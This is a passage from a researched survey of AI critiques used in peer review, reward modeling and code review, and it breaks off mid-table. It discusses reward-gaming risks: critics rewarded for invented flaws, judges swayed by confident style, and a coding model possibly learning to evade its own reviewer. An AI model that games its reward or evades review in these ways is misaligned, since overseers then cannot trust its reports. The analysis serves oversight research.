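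*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial, which took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. Each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system checked the paper in several stages, using tools to run code and search the web, and then criticized and revised its own review. Everyone could see which review came from the AI. The AI gave no score or recommendation, so people still made the decisions.

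In a voluntary survey, respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones for finding technical errors and raising points they had not considered. They also thought that the AI reviews were more likely to make technical errors and to overemphasize minor issues. Members of the program committee, who reviewed papers or recommended decisions, answered further questions about the AI reviews:

| Statement about the AI review | Agreed | Disagreed |
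|---|---|---|
| It found concerns that a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It overlooked points that a human reviewer would likely have caught | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed the respondent's evaluation or interpretation of the paper | 13.8% | 55.6% |

Nearly half of these respondents thought the AI had found something difficult to catch, but fewer than one in seven said it changed their view of the paper. Some may have dismissed useful criticism, while others may have been right not to change their minds, since a paper can have a real flaw and still deserve acceptance, or have so many flaws that one more makes no difference. Some may also have been influenced without noticing or admitting it. The survey shows that reviewers valued the critiques, but not whether the conference made better decisions.

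There is no list of correct publication decisions to compare AI reviews with. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point this out in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, citing the NeurIPS conference, which had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. Each time, about half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. An AI review that leads to the same decision as a human one may therefore only reproduce a decision that was partly random. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by having 45 scientists rate individual criticisms, 2,960 in total, of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists spent 469 hours deciding first whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, and finally whether it had enough evidence behind it.

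On a combined measure of all three, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. GPT-5.2 scored higher because its correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported, although all the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human. The comparison probably favored the AI reviewers somewhat, because the researchers limited them to five criticisms per paper, which made them leave out their weaker points, while human reviews averaged 8.8. A developer could set the same limit for a critic, which might also keep raters from adding up trivial complaints.

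The AI reviewers also tended to exaggerate minor issues, as they did at AAAI-26, which can lead a rater to reject the better of two answers even when every criticism is true. About 21% of criticisms overlapped between pairs of AI reviewers, compared with about 3% between pairs of human reviewers. A rater who sees the same complaint in three AI critiques may therefore treat it as three independent opinions when it is closer to one.

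*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating critiques from scores. In one version, an AI system writes a critique without a score, and people record what they agree with, what they disagree with and what is missing before they judge the paper. In the other, a person writes the critique and an AI system assigns the score that fits it best. A large difference between this score and the reviewer's own would show the person making the final decision that the reviewer's comments and verdict do not match. This comparison would catch a case like the summary of Yafa's story, where a rater reported a critical error but gave full marks.

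Wang and colleagues tried both versions on a single borderline paper, with ChatGPT-5.1 and four human supervisors. The AI system found reviews whose scores did not fit their reasoning. All four supervisors found it easier to check an AI critique than to review a paper the usual way, but only two chose to consult the paper itself. Someone who reads only the critique cannot notice an important flaw that it leaves out, and may judge the paper entirely by what the critique mentions. The trial is far too small to determine how much a critique anchors people's judgment, or whether checking one leads to better decisions than reading the paper unaided.

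## Critiques that train models without a human rater

A better verdict is useful for alignment only if it leads to a better model. This fifth premise has less direct evidence than the premises about finding and explaining flaws. Developers have also started to use critiques in a way that the 2022 experiment did not test. One model critiques another model's answer, or its own, and the resulting score or revision goes into training without anyone reading the critique.

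### The missing comparison

McAleese and colleagues describe the ideal test of a critic. Developers would collect ratings from raters with critiques and from raters without them, train a model on each set with RLHF, and compare the code the two models write. The researchers did not run this test because of the cost. They assumed instead that helping raters catch more bugs would produce better data and therefore a better model. No one else appears to have published the comparison.

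The assumption is plausible, but it depends on which mistakes the critiques correct. Suppose a model sometimes closes the files it opens and sometimes leaves them open. Closing them is better, and raters who compare two such programs pick the better one with probability p. If their mistakes are independent, the number of comparisons a developer needs to find out which version raters prefer is roughly proportional to

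p(1 − p) / (2p − 1)².

This is 6 when p is 60% and about 2.5 when p is 65%. Critiques that raise accuracy from 60% to 65% would therefore let the developer learn the same thing from fewer than half as many ratings. That would save money, but the finished model might be no better than one trained on a larger number of unassisted ratings.

Now suppose most raters prefer the version that leaves files open because it is shorter, so that p is only 40%. Collecting more ratings would only make the reward model more certain of the wrong order, whereas critiques that raise p to 60% would reverse it. A critic that convinces raters of the same false claim could turn a correct order into a wrong one. Average accuracy does not distinguish these cases, so even if critiques made raters' verdicts more accurate on average, their effect on training would remain uncertain.

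The comparison would also need a final test that doesn't depend on the critic. If raters used the critic to judge the two finished models, they might prefer the one that had learned the critic's mistakes. For code, hidden tests could compare the models, at least on errors that tests can detect.

### What happened to critics at OpenAI

In June 2024, OpenAI announced that it was beginning to integrate "CriticGPT-like models" into its rating work and planned to scale up the research and put it into practice. Later public confirmation that critics became a routine part of rating is hard to find, although there may be some in a system card or a report on rating work. It is also unclear which tasks critics might have covered, or whether raters still use them.

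In late 2025, Trębacz and colleagues judged CriticGPT unsuitable for deployment. This suggests that raters did not routinely use CriticGPT itself, but they may have received a successor, since OpenAI had announced similar models.

The group that built CriticGPT had also broken up. It was the part of OpenAI's Superalignment team that worked on scalable oversight. OpenAI had set up Superalignment in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and Leike co-led it. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, about six weeks before the CriticGPT paper appeared, and Leike moved to Anthropic. OpenAI lists McAleese among the core contributors to o1, its first reasoning model, and Trębacz went on to work on automated code review. Work on critiques continued, but its visible results were for programmers. The team with the most reason to run the missing comparison no longer existed,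 which may help explain why it has not appeared.

### Constitutional AI

The best-known way to train on critiques without a rater dates from 2022, the same year as the experiment on summaries. In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced that December, people write a list of principles and the model applies them to its own answers. One principle might be that an answer should not help anyone commit a crime. The method works like this:

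1. The model answers a request that is likely to produce a harmful answer. For example, someone asks how to open a neighbor's locked shed, and the model explains how to pick the lock.
2. The developers show the model its answer and one of the principles, and ask for a critique. The model points out that its instructions could help a burglar.
3. The model rewrites the answer, for example by suggesting that the person ask the neighbor for the key.
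4. The developers train the model to give the rewritten answer without going through the critique.
5. The retrained model writes pairs of answers to new requests, and an AI judge chooses the one that fits a principle better. These choices train a reward model, which the developers then use for reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

The critique in step 2 is used only to produce the revision. No rater confirms it, and the model does not learn to repeat it. In step 5, AI judgments replace only some of the human ones. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), the reward model learned from AI judgments of harmlessness and human judgments of helpfulness.

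People also still choose the principles, so some of their judgment moves from individual answers to general rules. A general rule gives a critic much of what it needs to judge a response to a request for help with a burglary, but it helps less with subtle bugs. The principle that code should be correct doesn't help a critic notice that three entries of a list refer to the same object.

AI judgments are now common in other parts of training too. In a lecture for a course on RLHF, Lambert describes developers using language models to write requests, generate answers, label preferences and verify answers for reinforcement learning.

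### How a critique-writing reward model learns

An ordinary reward model returns only a score, while a generative reward model writes a critique that ends in a score. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative reward model called DeepSeek-GRM, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its main version started from Google's Gemma-2-27B.

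DeepSeek-GRM reads a request and one or more answers. It writes principles suited to the request, then critiques the answers, then scores each one from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues let the model write its own principles because they consider fixed lists, such as the one in Constitutional AI, too narrow and inflexible.

Suppose a user wants a Python function that removes repeated items from a list but keeps the rest in order:

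```python
def dedupe(items):                     # answer A
    return list(dict.fromkeys(items))

def dedupe(items):                     # answer B
    return list(set(items))
```

Both functions remove the repeats, but B uses a Python set, which does not preserve order, so only A does what the user asked. DeepSeek-GRM might write a principle that the result must keep the original order, point out that B can change it, and give A an 8 and B a 4.

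To train the model, the researchers need examples with a known best answer, which they take from existing preference data. Training has two stages.

In the first, a model that has not yet had this training writes several assessments of each example. The researchers throw out assessments that give the highest score to the wrong answer, and drop examples that the model gets right every time. They then train the model to imitate the remaining assessments. Because the model rarely gets some examples right, they also collect assessments that it writes after they tell it the best answer.

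The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of assessments of the same answers. An assessment earns 1 if it gives the highest score to the best answer and −1 if it doesn't. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If three of four assessments are right, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each right assessment has an advantage of about 0.58, and the wrong one has about −1.73. Training makes the right assessments more likely and the wrong one less likely. If all four are right, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the example.

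This reward does not depend on whether the critique is true. Suppose a second assessment also gives A an 8 and B a 4, but justifies the scores with the false claim that "B crashes on an empty list". It would earn the same reward as the assessment about order. CriticGPT's raters, by contrast, answered separate questions about whether a critique caught the inserted bug and whether it invented a bug.

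A correct verdict can come with poor reasoning. Liu and colleagues observed that when a hint gave the model the best answer, it sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. Assessments written with hints still helped teach the model to choose the best answer, since removing them from the first stage lowered its average benchmark score from 68.8 to 68.0.

### Voting among critiques

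A critique-writing reward model can produce a different assessment each time, so developers can add up the scores from many attempts. Liu and colleagues also trained a second reward model, which they call a meta reward model, to predict which assessments are reliable. They then counted only the better half. Here is an invented example with four assessments of the two functions:

| Main point of the critique | Score for A | Score for B | Predicted reliability |
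|---|---|---|---|
| B can change the order | 8 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Both work, but A is clearer | 7 | 6 | 0.6 |
| A is harder to read | 5 | 8 | 0.3 |
| A can change the order (false) | 3 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Total of all four | 23 | 28 | |
| Total of the two most reliable | 15 | 11 | |

The filtered vote chooses the right function where a simple vote chooses the wrong one. But the meta reward model does not check the claims either. In its training data, an assessment is labeled correct if its scores put the best answer first, so a false critique with the right scores is still a positive example.

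Liu and colleagues tested how often different reward models chose the best answer on four sets of benchmark tasks. The table's middle column gives the average, and the last column covers the set whose tasks have verifiable answers.

| Reward model | Average | Verifiable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, same starting model | 68.6 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one assessment | 69.9 | 59.8 |
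| DeepSeek-GRM, vote among 32 | 71.0 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, filtered vote among 32 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 57.6 |

Writing one critique raised the average score only 1.3 points above the ordinary reward model's, while using 32 critiques and a filter raised it 4.2 points, enough to beat GPT-4o. On one of the four benchmarks, a simple vote among 32 assessments did about as well as a 671-billion-parameter version of the method, so a developer can use repeated critiques instead of a much larger judge.

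On verifiable tasks, however, the ordinary reward model did better than DeepSeek-GRM even when DeepSeek-GRM used the filtered vote, so a developer who only wants a score may do better without the explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model may pick up hidden features of an answer, while a model that writes critiques must reason well enough to examine the answer thoroughly. This resembles the gap between discriminators and critics in the summary experiment.

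The wording of a critique can also have little effect on the score. Liu and colleagues retrained CLoud, an earlier method that writes a critique and then produces a score separately. Voting among eight attempts raised CLoud's average by 0.3 points, compared with 2.7 for DeepSeek-GRM. They attribute the small gain to CLoud's scores barely varying even when its critiques changed a lot. If so, reading a critique might reveal very little about why an answer scored badly.

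### Whether the trained models improve

Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-GRM to choose the best answers on benchmarks, but left its use in reinforcement learning to future work, partly because writing critiques takes much more computation than producing only a score. By 2026 DeepSeek had apparently begun using critiques in training. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of technical notes on the company's V4 models, describes a model that acts as its own critique-writing reward model on tasks that are hard to verify, learning to answer and to evaluate at the same time.

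Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, used a related method for Kimi K2 in 2025. On tasks such as creative writing, the model wrote several answers and compared them in pairs using written criteria. Some criteria described general qualities such as clarity, some ruled out tricks such as opening with a compliment to the user, and people wrote others for particular situations. Moonshot also kept training the critic on tasks with verifiable answers, hoping this would make it a better judge of tasks without them.

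Kimi K2's criteria discouraged disclaimers and favored clear, single answers, and Moonshot warned that the model might therefore sound more certain than it should. People had written the criteria, but no human rater checked whether a particular answer needed a caveat.

Both companies produced capable models, but those models also depended on their training data, their design and other kinds of reward, so we can't tell from their performance how much the critiques contributed.

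*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a controlled comparison, though it does not involve written critiques. The researchers trained one reward model on high-quality human labels and another on labels that a pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet generated without human supervision, then used each to train a chat assistant. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels was better at chat and safety but worse at math and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were of higher quality.

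That result shows that human labels are not always necessary for a competitive assistant. But another AI reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, graded the answers, so the test may have favored whatever AI judges tend to like. The test also compared training with and without human labels, so it does not settle the fifth premise, which is about how raters with critiques compare to raters without them.

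There is similar evidence about judges. In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), a judge model trained on human-labeled preferences did not outperform one trained on artificial preferences, and it improved less with each round. But other researchers had got slightly better results by training ordinary reward models on the same human labels, so human labels may be more useful for one kind of judge than for another. The study did not test which judge would train a better assistant.

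### Rewarding critiques that lead to better revisions

Developers can also train a critic by checking whether its critiques help a model correct its answers. For example, a model writes a program, the critic criticizes it, and the model revises it. The critic earns a reward if the new version passes a set of tests. The second stage of *Critique-RL* uses a reward of this kind.

This encourages specific critiques, because "a set does not preserve order" is more useful to the model than "the code has a bug". It also allows critiques to be judged by their effect, without asking a rater whether they sound right.

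It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the critique. Suppose 30% of programs pass their tests at first, 38% pass after the model tries again without a critique, and 42% pass after it revises them using one. The critique appears to add 12 points, but 8 of those come from the second attempt. *Reward Engine* (2026) cites earlier research showing that prompting a model again can account for gains that others had credited to critiques. The rewritten summaries in the 2022 experiment raised the same problem. Reviewing work on self-correction, McAleese and colleagues write that it has succeeded more clearly when the model receives additional information than when it relies only on its own critique.

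A false critique can also lead to a good revision. If the critic claims that answer B crashes on an empty list, the model may rewrite the function using `dict.fromkeys`, which happens to fix the order. The tests then pass, and the critic is rewarded for an invented bug. This does no immediate harm, because the user gets a working function. But raters will have to deal with the false claims the critic learned to make if a developer later gives it to them.

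Conversely, a critique can be right but the model may be unable to make the repair. The method needs a reliable test of the revised answer, so it works best on tasks where developers can already check the result. Using the critic on a policy proposal or an argument about alignment assumes that what it learned on tasks with tests will carry over.

### The case for leaving out the rater

The most obvious argument for training without human raters is the time they take. Raters in the CriticGPT study needed fifty minutes per answer, so a million answers would take more than 830,000 hours. A reward model can get through far more answers than a group of raters could, even if it writes 32 critiques of each one.

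In ordinary RLHF, a reward model, not a human, already scores the answers during reinforcement learning, so adding a written critique to the score doesn't remove a human check. The critique gives developers something to read if they want to investigate a strange score, although the CLoud result is a reason not to treat it as a full explanation.

Raters don't catch every faulty critique either, as their mistakes with CriticGPT's invented bugs showed. A developer who wants better labels for today's models has a good reason to use an automatic critic if it chooses the better answer more often than an assisted rater does. Liu and colleagues present their method as a way to extend human oversight, and recommend keeping people involved.

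### The case against

The main objection to this use of critiques is that it abandons their original purpose, which was to give people something easier to check than the answer. If nobody checks the critique, how easy it is to check makes no difference to oversight. The critique becomes intermediate reasoning that may improve the score, and in DeepSeek-GRM a single critique improved it only slightly.

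People working with CriticGPT reduced the number of hallucinated bugs and nitpicks in its critiques, though they did not make the critiques more comprehensive. Training without a human rater removes this help. If someone has already identified the right answer, a program can check that the score favors it. On new requests, an invented flaw can lower the score of a good answer without anybody noticing.

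*Reward Engine* notes that AI judges can be biased by the order in which answers appear and by how the answers look. Liu and colleagues shuffled the answers before each vote to reduce the effect of order. Shuffling does not reduce the effect of presentation, because an answer keeps its confident tone or neat formatting wherever it appears. A model trained against such a judge can earn higher scores by learning to write in a style the judge scores highly.

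The risk is greater when the same model writes the answer and the critique, as with Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's V4. If the model wrongly treats sets as preserving order, all 32 critiques may miss the fault in answer B, and the unanimous vote will look more trustworthy than it is.

These objections are less serious when a developer can regularly test the critic on questions with known answers and use it only on similar tasks. They are much more serious for the long-term purpose of critiques, where the developer needs a reason to trust the critic on questions without known answers. Having a person check each claimed flaw was supposed to provide that reason.

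Some recent methods restore part of that check. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains a critique-writing reward model on 60,000 pairs of answers, of which 12,000 come with critiques derived from human ones and the other 48,000 with only a verdict. This gives the model some examples of flaws that people pointed out, at a fraction of the cost of collecting critiques for every pair. *Reward Engine* instead tests a reward against counterexamples before using it, repeats the earlier tests after every repair, and keeps the reward fixed while it is in use. A developer could include answers with invented flaws among those counterexamples and reject any critic that marks the answers down for them.

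## AI reviewers for people who check AI-written code

In code review, a person usually still reads the critique. Before new code joins a project, its author submits the proposed changes as a pull request. Colleagues comment on it, and someone then merges it into the shared code. AI reviewers now comment too, and developers decide how to respond. Because AI systems also write many of the changes, the arrangement often resembles the one in the CriticGPT study.

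OpenAI's AI reviewer is part of Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz and colleagues report that it reviews every pull request inside the company and that, by October 2025, it was also handling more than 100,000 external ones a day. They trained the reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the models that also write Codex's code. They write that CriticGPT "shaped our methods", but they do not call the reviewer its successor, and there is no sign that OpenAI built the reviewer from CriticGPT.

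### From snippets to whole projects

CriticGPT saw a request and a single block of code, which is often too little to judge a change to a large program. In this invented example, a pull request alters the last line of a function:

```python
# changed in the pull request
def find_orders(customer):
    orders = lookup(customer)
    return orders or None        # previously: return orders

# in another file, unchanged
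for order in find_orders(customer):
    print(order)
```

The function used to return an empty list for a customer with no orders, so the loop did nothing. It now returns `None`, so the loop crashes. A reviewer that receives only the changed lines can at best warn that some other part of the program might not expect `None`. A reviewer with access to all the project's files can find the loop. If it can also run code, it can reproduce the crash and give the developer a specific claim to check.

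When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 both abilities, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review helped further. They say little about how they trained it, including which examples or rewards they used. In a talk about the project, Trębacz said the reviewer should highlight problems someone would want fixed, and that its training should not depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

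OpenAI hired very experienced software engineers to judge the comments in these comparisons, but Trębacz said they still found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code was not their own. Repository access lets an AI reviewer find problems that span several files, but the person checking its comments may then need to understand those files too.

### How sure the reviewer should be

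A reviewer's precision is the share of its comments that are right, and its recall is the share of real problems that it catches. Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall for higher precision, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want comments with a high value of

P(correct) × damage avoided − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

A comment is worth showing if this is above zero, which means that its chance of being right must exceed

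(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (damage avoided + cost of a false alarm).

Imagine that an AI reviewer suspects a program will charge a customer twice if the connection drops during a payment. Missing the bug would cost an hour of work, and checking the comment takes a person ten minutes. The costs below are invented and in minutes:

| Who or what uses the comment | Damage avoided | Checking | False alarm | Minimum chance of being right |
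|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy developer | 60 | 10 | 30 | 44% |
| Paid rater who rejects false claims | 60 | 10 | 5 | 23% |
| Paid rater who often believes them | 60 | 10 | 50 | 55% |
| Automatic check during training | 60 | 0 | 5 | 8% |

If the comment has a 30% chance of being right, showing it to the developer loses 13 minutes on average, while showing it to the first rater gains 4.5. A false alarm may lead the developer to delay a release, rewrite working code or pay less attention to the next comment. The first rater, whose job includes checking claims, only has to delete the false one.

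A critic needs a higher threshold for reporting problems to a rater who believes false claims than to the developer, because those claims lead to bad training labels. The right threshold therefore depends on how well the critic's readers reject false claims, and CriticGPT's raters accepted some.

Trębacz and colleagues apply similar reasoning to automatic checks during training, which should catch as many mistakes as possible even if they raise more false alarms. These checks can also use information about the task that a reviewer of ordinary code has to guess. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using the same system to check code during training and to review it for people, because a model trained to pass its checks might learn to write overly cautious code that makes the system a worse reviewer.

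McAleese and colleagues could adjust this tradeoff with the length bonus in Force Sampling Beam Search. Codex users adjust it with written instructions, since the best setting varies between projects. Even a correct comment can be worse than no comment if the problem is trivial, such as a typo in a private research notebook. But a high threshold for commenting makes the reviewer withhold some correct warnings, so a review without comments is weaker evidence that the code is sound.

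### What developers do with the comments

OpenAI reports that Codex comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. These comments lead to code changes 46% of the time, compared with 53% for its comments on human-written pull requests.

Independent studies report both higher and lower rates. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 open-source Python projects. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analyzed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Each study counted something different as success:

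| Study | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changed the code after the comment | 46–53% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | Copilot 72.9%, Cursor 67.2%, Codex 54.8% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The project adopted the suggested code | AI reviewers 16.6%, human reviewers 56.5% |

A resolved discussion does not always mean that someone fixed the problem. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject quantities of zero or less. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3. The code then changes four times:

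1. The author reformats the line, which makes the comment outdated but fixes nothing.
2. The function rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero.
3. The function rejects both.
4. A change to another function makes it accept zero again.

Only the third version is correct, but a tool that treats a changed line as a repair would count the problem as fixed from the first version on. In Alenezi's test, such a rule wrongly reported a fix in 72.9% of the cases where the problem remained. The test used small, artificial code histories, so the figure does not show how often this happens in real projects.

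Acceptance rates can also understate how many comments developers accept. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments in which developers had replied. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. In another 112, the developer had written the code that way on purpose, and in 67 the comment was wrong. Most unresolved comments received no reply at all, so these reasons may not be typical.

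A reviewer with a higher acceptance rate is not necessarily more useful either. Copilot had the highest rate in that study, but only 18.1% of its resolved comments concerned functional defects (missing or faulty behavior), compared with 88.6% for Codex, which had the lowest rate. Zhong and colleagues also found that adopted AI suggestions increased code size and complexity more than adopted human suggestions did. Developers may have been right to reject some of the other AI suggestions.

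In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of AI-written pull requests that had comments only from AI reviewers, compared with 68.4% of those that had comments only from humans. They attribute much of the difference to noisy AI comments. But people may also have ignored the weaker pull requests, leaving them with only AI comments. The researchers also identified useful comments partly by searching for keywords, so they could have missed some.

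None of these rates measures how many defects the AI reviewers missed. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes at OpenAI needed later bug fixes, which is closer to the outcome that matters, but give no figures or comparison group.

### More code than people can review

AI reviewers are appearing as people struggle to keep up with AI-written code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer, and the company reached it in about ten months.

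By then, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Review changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These are shares of a growing total, which reached 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025. If the earlier figures hold for early 2025, people commented on 39 of those 100 and did not review 11. Of the later 310, they commented on about 65 and did not review about 99. People were therefore commenting on more pull requests than before, but about nine times as many had no human review.

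The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards, and He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality. But their measures would miss many defects, as well as code that is hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company and cannot show whether AI review prevented a decline.

The pattern in open-source AI research projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people are writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code. They also review a smaller share of AI-written pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

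AI review does not seem to have relieved the pressure on human reviewers. Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Those who used AI for reviewing found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume than those who did not, perhaps because overloaded developers were more likely to turn to AI. Even so, 78% of the respondents who answered questions about its effects thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster.

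*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later OpenAI system in which a separate agent, instead of the user, decides whether a coding agent may take an action outside its restricted environment.

### Where people look

An AI review can also change which parts of the code people examine. In Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 29 developers reviewed small programs containing problems that the researchers had inserted. The developers who started with a GPT-4 review kept 89% of the problems it reported and mostly looked at the places it had pointed out. They found more low-severity problems than developers working alone, but not more high-severity ones.

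The experiment was small and GPT-4 is now an old model, but one result does not depend on how good GPT-4 was. To test what a perfect AI reviewer might do, the researchers gave some developers a review that correctly described every inserted problem, and told them that an AI system had written it. These developers did not save time either, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

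*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomized trial at Meta in which code reviews took longer when reviewers saw AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised, because they felt obliged to check the fixes. The delay disappeared when Meta hid the fixes from reviewers unless they chose to open them.

Newman and colleagues asked how often developers ran into particular problems with AI review. These are the shares who answered "about half the time" or more:

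| Problem | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The AI comments missed important issues | 54% |
| The comments were too long or complicated | 53% |
| They worried that relying on AI had made their own review insufficient | 46% |
| The comments were inaccurate | 35% |
| The comments were difficult or slow to check | 28% |

Since most developers had trouble checking comments less often than that, the survey gives some support to the premise that critiques are easy to check. But people can think they have checked something properly when they haven't. One developer described incorrect comments that seemed to make sense and led people to introduce new problems into the code.

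*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) proposes showing people only the few parts of a change that most need their attention, with a reason for each. People would have less to read, but Tufano and colleagues' results suggest that they might overlook a serious flaw elsewhere. The developers Newman and colleagues surveyed favored having authors check their own code, with or without AI, before asking a colleague to review it. The false alarms are then handled by the author, who usually knows what the code is supposed to do.

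### Bugs the developer would not have found

Most of this work serves the near-term purpose of critiques, catching mistakes before they reach users. An AI reviewer that points out a missing test is useful even if the developer would have noticed it ten minutes later. Code review is a test of supervising a more capable system only when the AI reviewer finds a problem that the person could not have found alone but can confirm is real.

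Trębacz described something similar in her talk. More than once, she thought a Codex comment on her code was wrong, then investigated for an hour before discovering it was right. A developer with ten minutes to spare might have rejected the same comment, and the correct warning would have counted as a failure in the acceptance rate.

This matters if developers' reactions are also used to train the reviewer. Trębacz suggested that data from everyday use could provide training signals for recursive reward modeling. But if the reviewer is rewarded only when developers act on its comments, Christiano and colleagues' worry about models that report only what people will accept would apply to an ordinary software tool.

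OpenAI's tests do not isolate these cases. Trębacz and colleagues measured how many problems already confirmed by people GPT-5.1-Codex could find with different amounts of computation. It found a large share of the serious ones using far less computation than writing the code had taken. But the test included only confirmed problems, so it could not count any the reviewer found that people had missed.

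The reviewer also found fewer of the known problems in Codex-written code than in human-written code, and its performance on Codex-written code fell faster as the researchers reduced the computation. Because the same model writes and reviews the code, Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that it is learning to avoid its own checks. They can't measure this directly, so they compare how often the reviewer finds useful problems in code by Codex and by people. They consider it similarly effective on both so far, but the comparison is hard to interpret because a lower rate for Codex could mean either that the reviewer is missing Codex's mistakes or that Codex makes fewer of them.

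A more informative test would use bugs that careful developers missed and that later caused failures. Researchers could run the AI reviewer on the original code and show its comments to developers who do not know about the failures. This would measure how often the reviewer finds such bugs and how often developers believe it when it does.

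## Whether AI assistance can keep pace with stronger models

An AI reviewer that helps with today's code would also have to help with the code of later models, whose mistakes may be harder to find and explain. The sixth premise is that developers can keep up by using each assistant to help people train the next, and that the assistants stay trustworthy. McAleese and colleagues call critique "only the first step" of recursive reward modeling. They did not know when a second step would become worthwhile, or whether critiques could support one.

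### Two rounds on one function

A second step could be a model that critiques the critiques. Once raters can no longer tell whether a critique is right, this model would point out errors in it. Raters would have to judge this model's comments too, with help from the previous round's critic.

Take the function that should open only files inside `/safedir`. Suppose a stronger coding model uses the check that CriticGPT recommended:

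```python
def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if os.path.commonpath([full, "/safedir"]) != "/safedir":
        raise PermissionError(path)
    return open(full)
```

This keeps out similarly named directories but not symlinks, such as one at `/safedir/report` that points to `/etc/passwd`.

In round one, raters judge critic A without help, using the older version of the function. Critic A comments that a similarly named directory gets past the check. A rater calls the function with such a path, sees the file open and accepts the comment. Critic A also warns about symlinks. The rater, who has never used one, tries a few ordinary paths and marks the warning as a hallucinated bug. After many ratings like this, critic A reports problems with directory names and leaves out symlinks.

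In round two, developers train critic B to find errors in reviews. Another critic has reviewed `open_safe` and found nothing wrong. B replies that the review overlooked symlinks. The rater could settle this with two lines:

```python
os.symlink("/etc/passwd", "/safedir/report")
open_safe("/safedir/report")
```

But the rater asks A first, and A comments that `commonpath` compares whole directory names, so paths outside `/safedir` cannot pass. This is true of the path's text but doesn't address symlinks. If the rater relies on A's comment and rejects B's reply, B learns to leave out symlinks too, and every critic that raters later judge with B's help may learn the same.

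| What the rater judges | What the rater has to check |
|---|---|
| The function | Every way a path could lead out of the directory |
| A's comment that a similar name gets through | One call to the function |
| B's reply that the review overlooked symlinks | One link and one call |

The error spread because the rater consulted A instead of running the test. The extra level did not make the rater's job too difficult, since the check in the bottom row is no harder than the one above it. Developers could guard against such errors by adding known symlink bugs to each round's tests, but this approach only covers kinds of flaws that somebody has already thought of.

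### Experiments with several layers of critiques

The exam experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues also went beyond critiques of answers (the first layer) and judgments of those critiques (the second). On two subjects, people judged other people's work at a third layer, which drew on six earlier pieces of work:

| Subject | Answering alone | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Best vote with equal effort |
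|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49% | 58% | 61% | 67% | 63% |
| School math | 66% | 83% | 91% | 94% | 91% |

The last column shows the best result from using the same total labor for a majority vote at a lower layer. The third layer beat that result by two or three questions out of 64, which could easily be chance.

The participants then judged work by two versions of the model Qwen2.5, on harder exams where the model did better than they did:

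| Exam and model size | Person alone | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
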